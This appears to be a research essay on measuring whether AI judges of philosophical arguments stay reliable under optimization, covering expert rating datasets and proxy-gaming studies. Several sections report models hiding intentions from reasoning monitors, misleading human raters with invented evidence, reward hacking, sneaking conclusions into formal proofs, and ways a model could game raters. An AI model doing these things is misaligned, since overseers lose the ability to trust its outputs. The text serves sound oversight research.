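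Once an expert's ratings affect training, however, the model can learn to produce whatever that expert tends to overrate. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide things from that monitor. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bowen Baker and others, who found that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions. A developer with 20 willing philosophers might therefore ask ten of them to audit essays during training and keep the other ten away from the project until they grade a sealed group of essays.

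## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments as a partial standard

If philosophers grade a sealed group of essays on free will by how likely each conclusion seems, compatibilists will give high marks to compatibilist essays, and the scores will mostly reflect who was on the panel. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset around a narrower task, in which an expert reads a position and one critique of it, then rates how much the critique weakens the position.

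### Rating a critique instead of a conclusion

Suppose Alice argues for utilitarianism. Bob could reply with trolley cases, where people's verdicts seem to depend on more than an action's consequences, or he could argue that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley reply is more central but relies on intuition, and that the infinity reply is harder to dispute but hardly matters if Alice was only talking about finite worlds. They can also agree that if Alice has already defended the theory's counterintuitive verdicts, merely listing them again is a weak reply. These judgments depend on what Alice wrote, so raters always see a critique together with the position it attacks.

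Cooper and colleagues have no theoretical proof that critiques are easier to rate than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides of a debate often recognize the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. These observations are better evidence that philosophers can agree about arguments than that their judgments of them are correct.

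### The rubric and a failed critique

The September 2025 version of the dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, each made up of seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
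| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength × centrality |

If a critique's strength times its centrality is 0.25, someone who found the position compelling should lower their confidence in it by a quarter. Raters often can't say how to split this effect between the two scores. A critique showing that a voting system lacks some unimportant property, for example, could count as a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a central one. The team therefore compares raters only on the product. A critique that only appeals to authority gets a strength of zero, for example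 one that rejects dualism (the view that mind and body are distinct) because most philosophers do.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

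One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", fails because the premise is only a report of a belief, and an atheist can report that the Pope believes in God. A second critique, that the "ought" is in the second premise, succeeds because anyone who says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first.

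| | Failed critique, experts | Failed critique, Claude Opus 4 | Successful critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The two critiques open with almost the same words and reach the same correct conclusion, that the argument fails. A rater who judged them by style or conclusion would have given them the same score. The model's critique correctly describes the first premise as a statement about a belief, but still includes the objection that the premise "smuggles in" the moral claim.

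### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two ratings with a loss, which is zero if the ratings are identical. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between two raters' scores,

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the human rater rates clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with half the weight each. On the failed critique about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4's loss against Emery Cooper's rating is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

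Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the team measured the other raters and GPT-5, the best model it tested in 2025, against her first ratings.

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, and for Oesterheld the gap is well outside the margins of error of about 0.02.

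In a more careful test, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing each other's scores, and two more raters rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings and revised their ratings. The raters' initial scores had average losses of 0.081 to 0.127 against the average of everyone's final scores. Their final scores had losses of 0.058 to 0.069, and GPT-5's scores had a loss of 0.169.

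Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. On one critique, raters who disagreed about whether its conclusion was right still largely agreed on its strength. The project depends on this being true in general, but this is a single case.

Three large disagreements survived. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about the view that only active interference can make people unfree. The critique was that it is hard to see how someone born without legs could be freer than someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. The third was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and raters disagreed about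 whether the proposal's author had already taken this into account. Their ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

Only the disagreement about legs depended on an intuition. Across the whole dataset, the raters also found that differences of interpretation caused more trouble than differences of philosophical opinion. A developer can reduce differences of interpretation by writing clearer positions, but more context would not settle a disagreement that comes from conflicting intuitions.

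### How discussion can produce agreement without truth

Suppose four raters give a critique 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it deserves 0.8. After discussing it, they all settle on 0.5. They now agree, but their average is still 0.3 too low, and the rater who gave the correct score has abandoned it.

Discussion can also improve ratings. A rater who overlooked a sentence can correct the score after another rater points it out. Cooper and colleagues told raters to change their scores only for reasons of this kind, and never just because others disagreed. But some initial disagreements were about how much detail a critique needs before it refutes a position. Raters can settle that by adopting a convention, and they will then agree without having discovered anything about the critique.

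The final average is also a flattering yardstick, because each rater's final score is part of it. Cooper's second look at her own ratings gives better evidence. Before the discussion, and before she saw anyone else's scores, she rechecked most of her ratings on the test set. Her loss against the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Her colleagues couldn't have talked her into this, though her own final scores make up part of the average and she could consult the verdicts of the best model judges. (She felt that these helped little compared with simply rereading.)

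None of this rules out errors that all the raters share. The raters are a small group of collaborators and acquaintances, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions. As with the ladders of AI graders, a developer could compare groups that start with different philosophical views and discuss the same critiques separately. According to the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so other researchers can at least see how much the discussion changed the ratings.

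### Model raters in 2026

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings and was called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). The research group Epoch AI describes a model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect rater would score only about 85.

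*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with a test of decision theory and a test of logical consistency, which checks, for example, whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The best models were also well below the ceiling on LMCA, but their scores had been rising steadily since late 2024. On a rough extrapolation, they would approach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027.

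A high score on this test doesn't make a model a safe judge to optimize against. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the expert ratings. They also examined 100 critiques that were kept out of training and that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 critiques written by models, but to only 10% of the 42 written by people. It may have overrated the model-written critiques because their prose was fluent. The way the dataset was built may also have contributed, because the researchers had deliberately added model-written critiques that other model judges disagreed about or overrated.

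After training, the model gave none of the 100 critiques such a high score. It also kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not merely memorized the wording of good and bad ones. The researchers still expect reward hacking to be a major challenge once anyone optimizes a model against a judge like this.

Model judges can be too lenient in other philosophical tasks too. For 20 concepts, Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model repeatedly propose counterexamples to a definition while another copy repaired the definition. A model judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did, and the definitions grew wordier over time.

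### Rating answers at several stages of optimization

To detect decoupling, experts have to rate what the optimized model writes. Testing how well the model rates other people's critiques isn't enough. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used LMCA to test models' ratings of critiques, looking for side effects of training the models to avoid risk, and found their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged. This is a sensible check on a model's judgment, but a model could learn to write bad critiques that please a judge and still recognize a bad critique when rating one.

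A developer could instead take a fixed set of positions and have a model write many critiques of each. For every position, the judge picks the best of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates. The developer shuffles the winners together, hides which stage each came from, and has experts rate them. With invented numbers, the averages might look like this:

| Candidates | Judge's score | Experts' overall rating |
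|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

As the number of candidates increases from 1 to 16, the experts' rating rises by 0.13 and the judge's score rises by 0.25, a slope of 0.52. A slope below one is normal for a noisy judge. From 64 to 1,024 candidates, however, the judge's score rises by another 0.10 while the experts' rating falls by 0.11, a slope of −1.1, so by the experts' standard the judge's score no longer tracks quality.

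The number of ratings the developer needs depends on the smallest drop worth catching. Suppose overall ratings at each stage have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ between two stages, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of critiques per stage is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / δ² ≈ 1.41 / δ²

Some positions are easier to attack than others, and using the same ones at both stages cancels out this difference. If ratings for the same position correlate at 0.5 between stages, n falls by half. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per rating for short texts, so the last column is based on ten minutes.

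| Drop in overall rating | Critiques per stage, different positions | Critiques per stage, same positions | Rating time for two stages, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36 | 18 | 6 hours |
| 0.10 | 142 | 71 | 24 hours |
| 0.05 | 565 | 283 | 94 hours |

A study with 71 positions and all six stages would take 426 ratings, or about 71 hours. This is feasible and would probably be enough to detect the drop in the example. Identifying a plateau would be much harder, because the difference between two stages would have a margin of error of about 0.07, making a true rise of 0.05 hard to distinguish from no change. The developer should also choose which stages to compare before seeing the ratings, since measuring from whichever stage turned out highest would exaggerate the drop.

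Extra hours are better spent rating more critiques than getting second opinions. If a perfect rater would correlate at 0.85 with the experts, about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the experts' ratings reflects quality and 28% is noise. Rating every critique twice would cut the variance of the average rating by only 14%, while rating twice as many critiques would cut it by half. Some double ratings are still worthwhile, because without them the developer can't tell whether one expert has an unusual weakness.

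This design suits a model that writes critiques. For free-will essays, the developer could commission several critiques of each essay and have experts rate the critiques. If experts rate the strongest critique as more damaging for essays from later stages, the essays have become easier to refute.

### How a model could game the experts

Cooper and colleagues warn that a rater could do well on their data without understanding it. The long critiques the team wrote in its own distinctive style are almost always strong, while model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A judge trained on these ratings could therefore learn to reward length and the team's style, and a model optimized against that judge would learn to write long critiques in that style.

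Experts might be fooled in the same way. They rated critiques without seeing the source, but Cooper and colleagues say the source was often obvious. If raters have learned that machine-sounding prose usually comes with a bad argument, a model could raise its ratings just by sounding less like a machine. In the staged test, that gain could offset a real decline in argument quality, so the experts' curve would not show it.

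A developer could have someone rewrite the critiques from every stage in the same plain style and at a similar length before the experts see them, and could also include pairs like the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia, which look alike but differ completely in quality. If the experts stopped telling the better critique in each pair from the worse one, their other ratings would deserve less trust.

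When experts rate critiques of an essay, a model can also game the rubric by making the essay ambiguous. If a position has several plausible readings, raters mainly use the one that makes the critique weakest. This is fair to authors whose wording was merely careless, but it also protects essays that are vague on purpose. The rubric scores the clarity of critiques but not of positions, so a developer who grades essays by how well they survive critiques would need to add a clarity score for positions.

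### Better arguments and better judgments

Cooper and colleagues also assume that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a related idea, that rewarding a model for good moral arguments would make it a better moral judge. They had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, from an assigned ethical viewpoint such as Kantian or utilitarian. The same model then judged which argument in every pair was better, and the researchers rewarded it for the arguments that won.

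The judge looked sound at the start. On pairs of human-written arguments where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose the one that crowd workers preferred 78.5% of the time. Training then had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
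| Accepts a questionable framing from the user | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and used more words like "must" and "should", but it did not become a better judge of moral questions. A developer who tracked only its consistency would have thought it had improved. Retesting the judge on human-written arguments would have given mixed results. On pairs where it was consistent both before and after training, it agreed with the crowd about as often as before (82.2% against 82.4%), but the share of pairs without a consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

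No human rated the trained model's arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether they really improved without improving its judgment or only became better at getting the model's own approval. Blind expert ratings of arguments from several stages of training would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### What readers' approval measures

Asking ordinary readers which answers they prefer would be much cheaper. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in how nuanced the advice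 seemed.

"Correct" here means that the advice seemed correct to readers. The study measured readers' impressions, which matter if people are going to follow the advice, but the readers had no known correct answers to check it against either. They may also have found advice trustworthy because it was warm and well organized.

Style could seriously distort ratings of moral arguments, and raters' beliefs about the author also affect them. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's on almost every dimension. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the way the answers were written, and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. The 230 participants in *The Moral Turing Test*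 (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) preferred the models' moral assessments overall, but were less likely to agree with an assessment if they thought a machine had written it. Their guess about the source doesn't change how good the argument is, so approval that depends on the guess can't be a pure measure of quality.

Experts' judgments can be just as poor a measure of correctness if the experts are given the wrong task. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of which were by the model. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, according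 to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), while people without a background in philosophy did little better than chance.

This experiment measured how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's. A model that reproduced Dennett's mistakes perfectly would have passed, and one that gave better answers than Dennett might have been easy to spot. The experts' 49% failure rate shows only that the model's answers sounded enough like Dennett, not that the experts found them good. To learn about quality, the researchers would have had to give the experts a different task, such as rating how well each of the five answers withstood the best objection to it.

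## Rehearsing detection in fields where the answers are known

To learn how often an alarm is right, a developer needs training runs in which somebody knows whether quality fell. Such runs are possible in reading comprehension, programming and law, but not in philosophy. The setup is the same as in the earlier experiments with a hidden standard. Here the standard is an answer key, preferably from a field that also involves arguing in prose. During the run, the developer records only signals that would also exist for essays on free will, such as length, consistency and disagreement between judges. Afterwards the developer uses the key to find when accuracy stopped rising, sets alarms that would have gone off at that point, and then uses the same alarms in philosophy.

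This requires less than Cummins did, since the answer key covers neighboring subjects and not the disputed one, but the step from those subjects to the disputed one needs separate evidence. A developer can get some by tuning the alarms on law and testing them in other fields with answer keys. If the alarms work in all five fields of a random sample, they could still fail in up to 45% of such fields (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Success in all of 20 fields would lower that limit to 14%. These limits apply only to fields with answer keys, so they don't cover philosophy, which has none.

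### Wrong answers that became more convincing

An early experiment of this kind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model against a reward model built from people's preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering task, one built for the task and one built from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate human checkers, who wrote only two or three simple tests each in a pilot study.

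People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a passage and ten for a program.

| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

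Training hardly changed the model's accuracy. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. The trained model argued more consistently, so a check that counted contradictions would have shown an improvement. It also invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector that worked on planted faults would work on the models from the RLHF experiment. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and tested it on a model that developers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one correct program, the probe picked out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On the RLHF models, a similar probe did little better than chance, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. Success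 on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch faults that a model picks up while being trained to please a judge.

The experiment had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. When the researchers gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this for only one of the three setups, the one that used passages and the general reward model, and didn't repeat the human study.

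This weakens the 2024 results as evidence about ordinary training. But a judge without the passage may be better for rehearsing philosophy, because a judge of free-will essays can't look up the answer either. A developer could show the judge none, a quarter, half or all of each passage and record when persuasion starts to earn more reward than accuracy. The outcome isn't obvious, because when Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts to the passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

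They also found a warning sign detectable without an answer key. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. Anyone could have noticed this bias by counting letters, or by swapping the two options and asking again.

### A legal model that stopped answering

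The warning signs were even plainer in *Better Call Reward*, a study of legal reasoning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for the number of citations and legal terms in its text and for the text's length. They put these three measures on a common scale and weighted them 1, 0.7 and 0.3, with no reward for correct answers. The model then answered 320 new yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, with instructions to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

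| Measure | Before training | After training | Needs the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 | No |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 | No |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 | No |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% | No |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% | Yes |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% | Yes |

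The missing answers account for the entire 43-percentage-point fall in accuracy. The 65.7% in the last row rests on about 35 responses, too few to show whether the model had retained its knowledge of law. The cause of the missing answers is also unclear. Longer responses scored higher up to about 308 words, but the researchers had capped responses at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model filled the space, and an answer placed at the end was cut off. It may also have learned to avoid giving definite answers. The experiment was run only once, and repeating it with a higher cap would help distinguish these explanations.

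A developer without the answer key could have seen more responses reaching the length limit and answers disappearing. KL divergence from the starting model would have been a poor warning sign, since it was still below 0.01 at step 45 of 476, when accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already dropped to 33%. The correlation between proxy and correctness was no better. Computing it requires the answer key, and it stayed close to zero throughout the run, ending at −0.02, so there was no drop to detect. The "regret gap" subtracts the gain in correctness from the gain in the proxy. The researchers calibrated it by assuming that the two moved together during the first tenth of training, which is doubtful here and which nobody could check in philosophy.

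The researchers had also built a score to catch lawyerly but empty answers. It needed no answer key and rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but it depended almost entirely on response length, which the training already rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored about 0.99, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

A free-will essay can fail in a similar way, by surveying every position and adopting none. A developer could require a one-sentence thesis at the top and count how often it is missing. But each legal question had a yes-or-no answer, whereas a good philosopher may conclude that the arguments don't settle the matter. The alarm would need a different threshold in philosophy, and the developer can't work it out from the legal runs. Those runs also can't prepare a developer for models like those of Wen and colleagues, which kept answering and argued more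 smoothly.

### Choosing a way of reasoning on checkable questions

Carl Shulman's plan would transfer whole ways of reasoning, rather than alarms, from checkable fields to philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would build several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to simplicity versus fit with the data. Developers would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best ones philosophical questions and trust their answers.

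Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but has two doubts about it. Success on checkable questions may mostly depend on finding simple theories that fit the data, and good philosophy may take something else. A system may also need the right intuitions to start from, because in ethics careful reasoning from bad starting points could lead to consistent mistakes. One reply is that human intuitions often go wrong through known biases, such as ignoring the scale of problems too large to picture, and a superintelligent system would presumably lack these biases. Developers could also blend the answers of several top systems to limit the effect of any one system's quirks.

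Neither reply deals with rules that make no difference to checkable questions. Suppose there are 16 systems, one for each combination of four yes-or-no rules. Two of the rules affect forecasts and proofs. The other two apply only in ethics, for example whether to give up a principle when it clashes with a strong intuition about a case. A perfect test on checkable questions would leave four systems tied for first, one for each combination of the ethical rules. Blending their answers would only average the options the developer happened to include.

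Selecting for success in fields with known answers could also favor a rule that misleads in other fields. Distrusting intuition works well in physics, where experiments can replace it. A system that distrusts intuition as much in ethics may have very little left to reason from.

A participant in a forum discussion makes the more modest claim that experimenters could select for "weak philosophical competence" in toy settings where they know the answers. The term means skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet obtain, but where a clearer framework leads to better predictions. For instance, experimenters might build a simulated society, have systems predict from theory what a new law would do to it, and then run the simulation. The participant expects developers to want this skill because it is useful, and makes no claim about questions such as what morality is, which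 seem to have no empirical answer.

Another participant objected that particle physics fits the definition, yet a system could excel at it and still fail to see which of its own actions well-informed people would consider terrible. The first participant replied that doing well in several such fields, without training in any of them, would be evidence of a general skill. A developer could test this by selecting systems on all but one of the toy settings and checking whether the selected systems also do best on the one left out.

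### How far training on checkable answers carries over

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer on a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained each version on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the type of reward. The last column below gives the length-adjusted percentage of open-ended prompts on which a model judge preferred that version's answer to a standard competitor's.

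| Training | Mathematics test | Open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, rewarded for correct answers | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Chat prompts, rewarded by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Rewarding correct answers also raised scores on open-ended prompts, but only about halfway to the reward model's result. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did no better, at 30.3. Across all eight versions, mathematics scores stayed between 77.6 and 81.0 while open-ended scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, and the version with the second-best mathematics score had the worst open-ended score. Choosing systems by their checkable results could therefore select one that does poorly on open-ended prompts.

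But the open-ended score is also a proxy. The chat-trained version may have learned to produce answers with features that both its reward model and the judge score highly. On a second benchmark, a gap of 77.0 to 62.8 remained after correcting for length and formatting. This makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the answers were truer.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether models judge philosophical critiques better when they "think", which means writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They had ten pairs of models, one in each pair with thinking and one without, rank critiques of the same position, and measured how far the rankings departed from an expert's. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was about 0.001. For comparison, random ratings had an error of 0.173,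 and the margin of error for each model was around 0.02.

The researchers' best guess, which they didn't test, is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the benefit doesn't extend to conceptual questions. In the same data, newer and larger models were generally better at ranking critiques, so some of what makes models better overall did carry over. Showing models worked examples also made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current training.

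### Whether philosophy differs in kind from science

The philosopher Timothy Williamson would expect more transfer. He holds that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. It seeks knowledge of its subject, advances through the small contributions of thousands of people, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. An April 2026 post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, argues that if philosophy's methods overlap this much with those of other sciences, an AI system that can do those sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and developers could set many copies to work on small problems in parallel.

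The post's author tentatively leans toward Wei Dai's opposite view. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to progress by different methods. It would therefore be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both. A commenter on the post adds that philosophy has nothing like the logic and set theory of mathematics, or like Solomonoff induction, a rough formal model of science that gives simpler hypotheses more weight and then updates on the data. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson's side has to explain why its methods are so much harder to formalize, why it progresses more slowly and why AI is worse at it.

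Williamson usually argues that each supposed difference between philosophy and the other sciences is minor or misdescribes one of them. In reply to the comment, his side can point out that mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before modern logic defined proof exactly, so a field can have good methods that nobody has formalized. Dai's side can answer that those mathematicians mostly agreed about which proofs worked, while philosophers don't agree in that way about arguments.

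In another exchange under the post, one commenter said that physicists can settle their definitions and move on, while philosophers have to keep examining the categories they reason with. The post's defender replied that every science uses words and can be misled by them, so philosophy differs only in degree. A third commenter thought that philosophy could proceed like any other science, but that people get stuck in wrong answers more easily because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observation doesn't correct mistakes.

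This last remark matters more for an alarm than whether philosophy counts as a science, because an alarm carries over if errors leave the same traces in both fields. Even if Williamson is right about method, the alarm could still fail, since sciences also differ from one another. The probe in the 2024 experiment had worked on one model that wrote flawed programs, but that success didn't establish whether it would work on models with a different training history. An alarm for padding could work well even if Dai is right about method, because a judge that rewards length will encourage padding in both legal answers and philosophical essays. A developer should therefore rehearse with the same judge that will grade the essays. Even this may not be enough, since the two reward models agreed on mathematics but not on open-ended prompts.

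### The parts of philosophy with answer keys

Some philosophical work can be checked directly, so part of the rehearsal can take place inside philosophy.

| What a developer can check | Errors this exposes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Invalid steps and missing premises | False premises |
| Whether the assumptions are consistent | Assumptions that contradict each other | Consistent assumptions that are false |
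| Known impossibility theorems | A theory that claims to meet conditions no theory can meet | Giving up the wrong condition |
| Quotations and summaries of texts | Invented quotations and misreported views | Accurate quotations that don't support the argument |
| Refutations published after the judge's training ended | Arguments the judge wrongly accepts | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

Proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Isabelle that verify every step of a formal proof, can do the first check. But somebody has to translate the English argument into formal language first, and a proof assistant doesn't check the translation. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models translated and proved in one go, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and the researchers found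 no systematic cheating.

The results were worse when the models had to settle on a translation before proving the conclusion. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an assumption during the proof, and in more than half of the cases examined, that assumption was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals the addition. DeepSeek-R1 tended instead to mistranslate the premises in the first stage, and its later work then matched the faulty translation. In one problem, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model judge checking for such errors missed it. A formal version of a free-will essay could shift between two meanings of "could have done otherwise" in the same way.

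An accurate translation doesn't settle whether the premises are true. A well-known argument against compatibilism relies on the premises that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature, and that, if determinism is true, these together settle everything people do. It also assumes a rule: if nobody has a choice about one thing, and nobody has a choice about the fact that it leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. It follows that, if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything they do. Lean could verify a formal version of this argument. Many compatibilists would accept that the proof is valid but reject the rule about choice, which the proof assumes.

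Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God illustrates what formal checking can and cannot do. In a 1970 sketch, he defined a God-like being as one with every positive property and set out axioms meant to show that such a being must exist. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Paleo, 2016) reports that an automated theorem prover found the axioms contradictory, so that any statement follows from them. In a 2022 mailing-list message, Benzmüller wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had noticed the contradiction before. He was replying to a mathematician who had called it a minor, fixable bug. One fix is to require that a thing's essence be a property the thing has.

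The repaired axioms are harder to judge. They imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, which would mean that nobody could ever have acted differently. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject an axiom, but they can't use a consistency check to decide which one.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, then settled three open questions about versions of the argument, with help from an AI assistant. One was whether, in a weaker logic than usual, a God-like being must exist if it possibly exists. One set of proofs passed every formal check but used an odd instance of the axiom that combining any number of positive properties gives a positive property. The proofs applied it to a combination of no properties. Benzmüller thought this too trivial to convince anyone and proved the results again with a version that requires at least two different properties. In one variant,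 that change made a God-like being impossible until Benzmüller also narrowed another clause. Both proof assistants accepted the theorems under either reading of the axiom, so choosing between them required a human argument about what Gödel's "any number" should cover.

Impossibility theorems have a similar limit. In population ethics, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy all the conditions on a certain list of plausible ones. If an essay offers a theory that supposedly satisfies them all, a judge that praises it has made a definite mistake. But if the essay drops one condition, the theorem can't show whether it dropped the right one.

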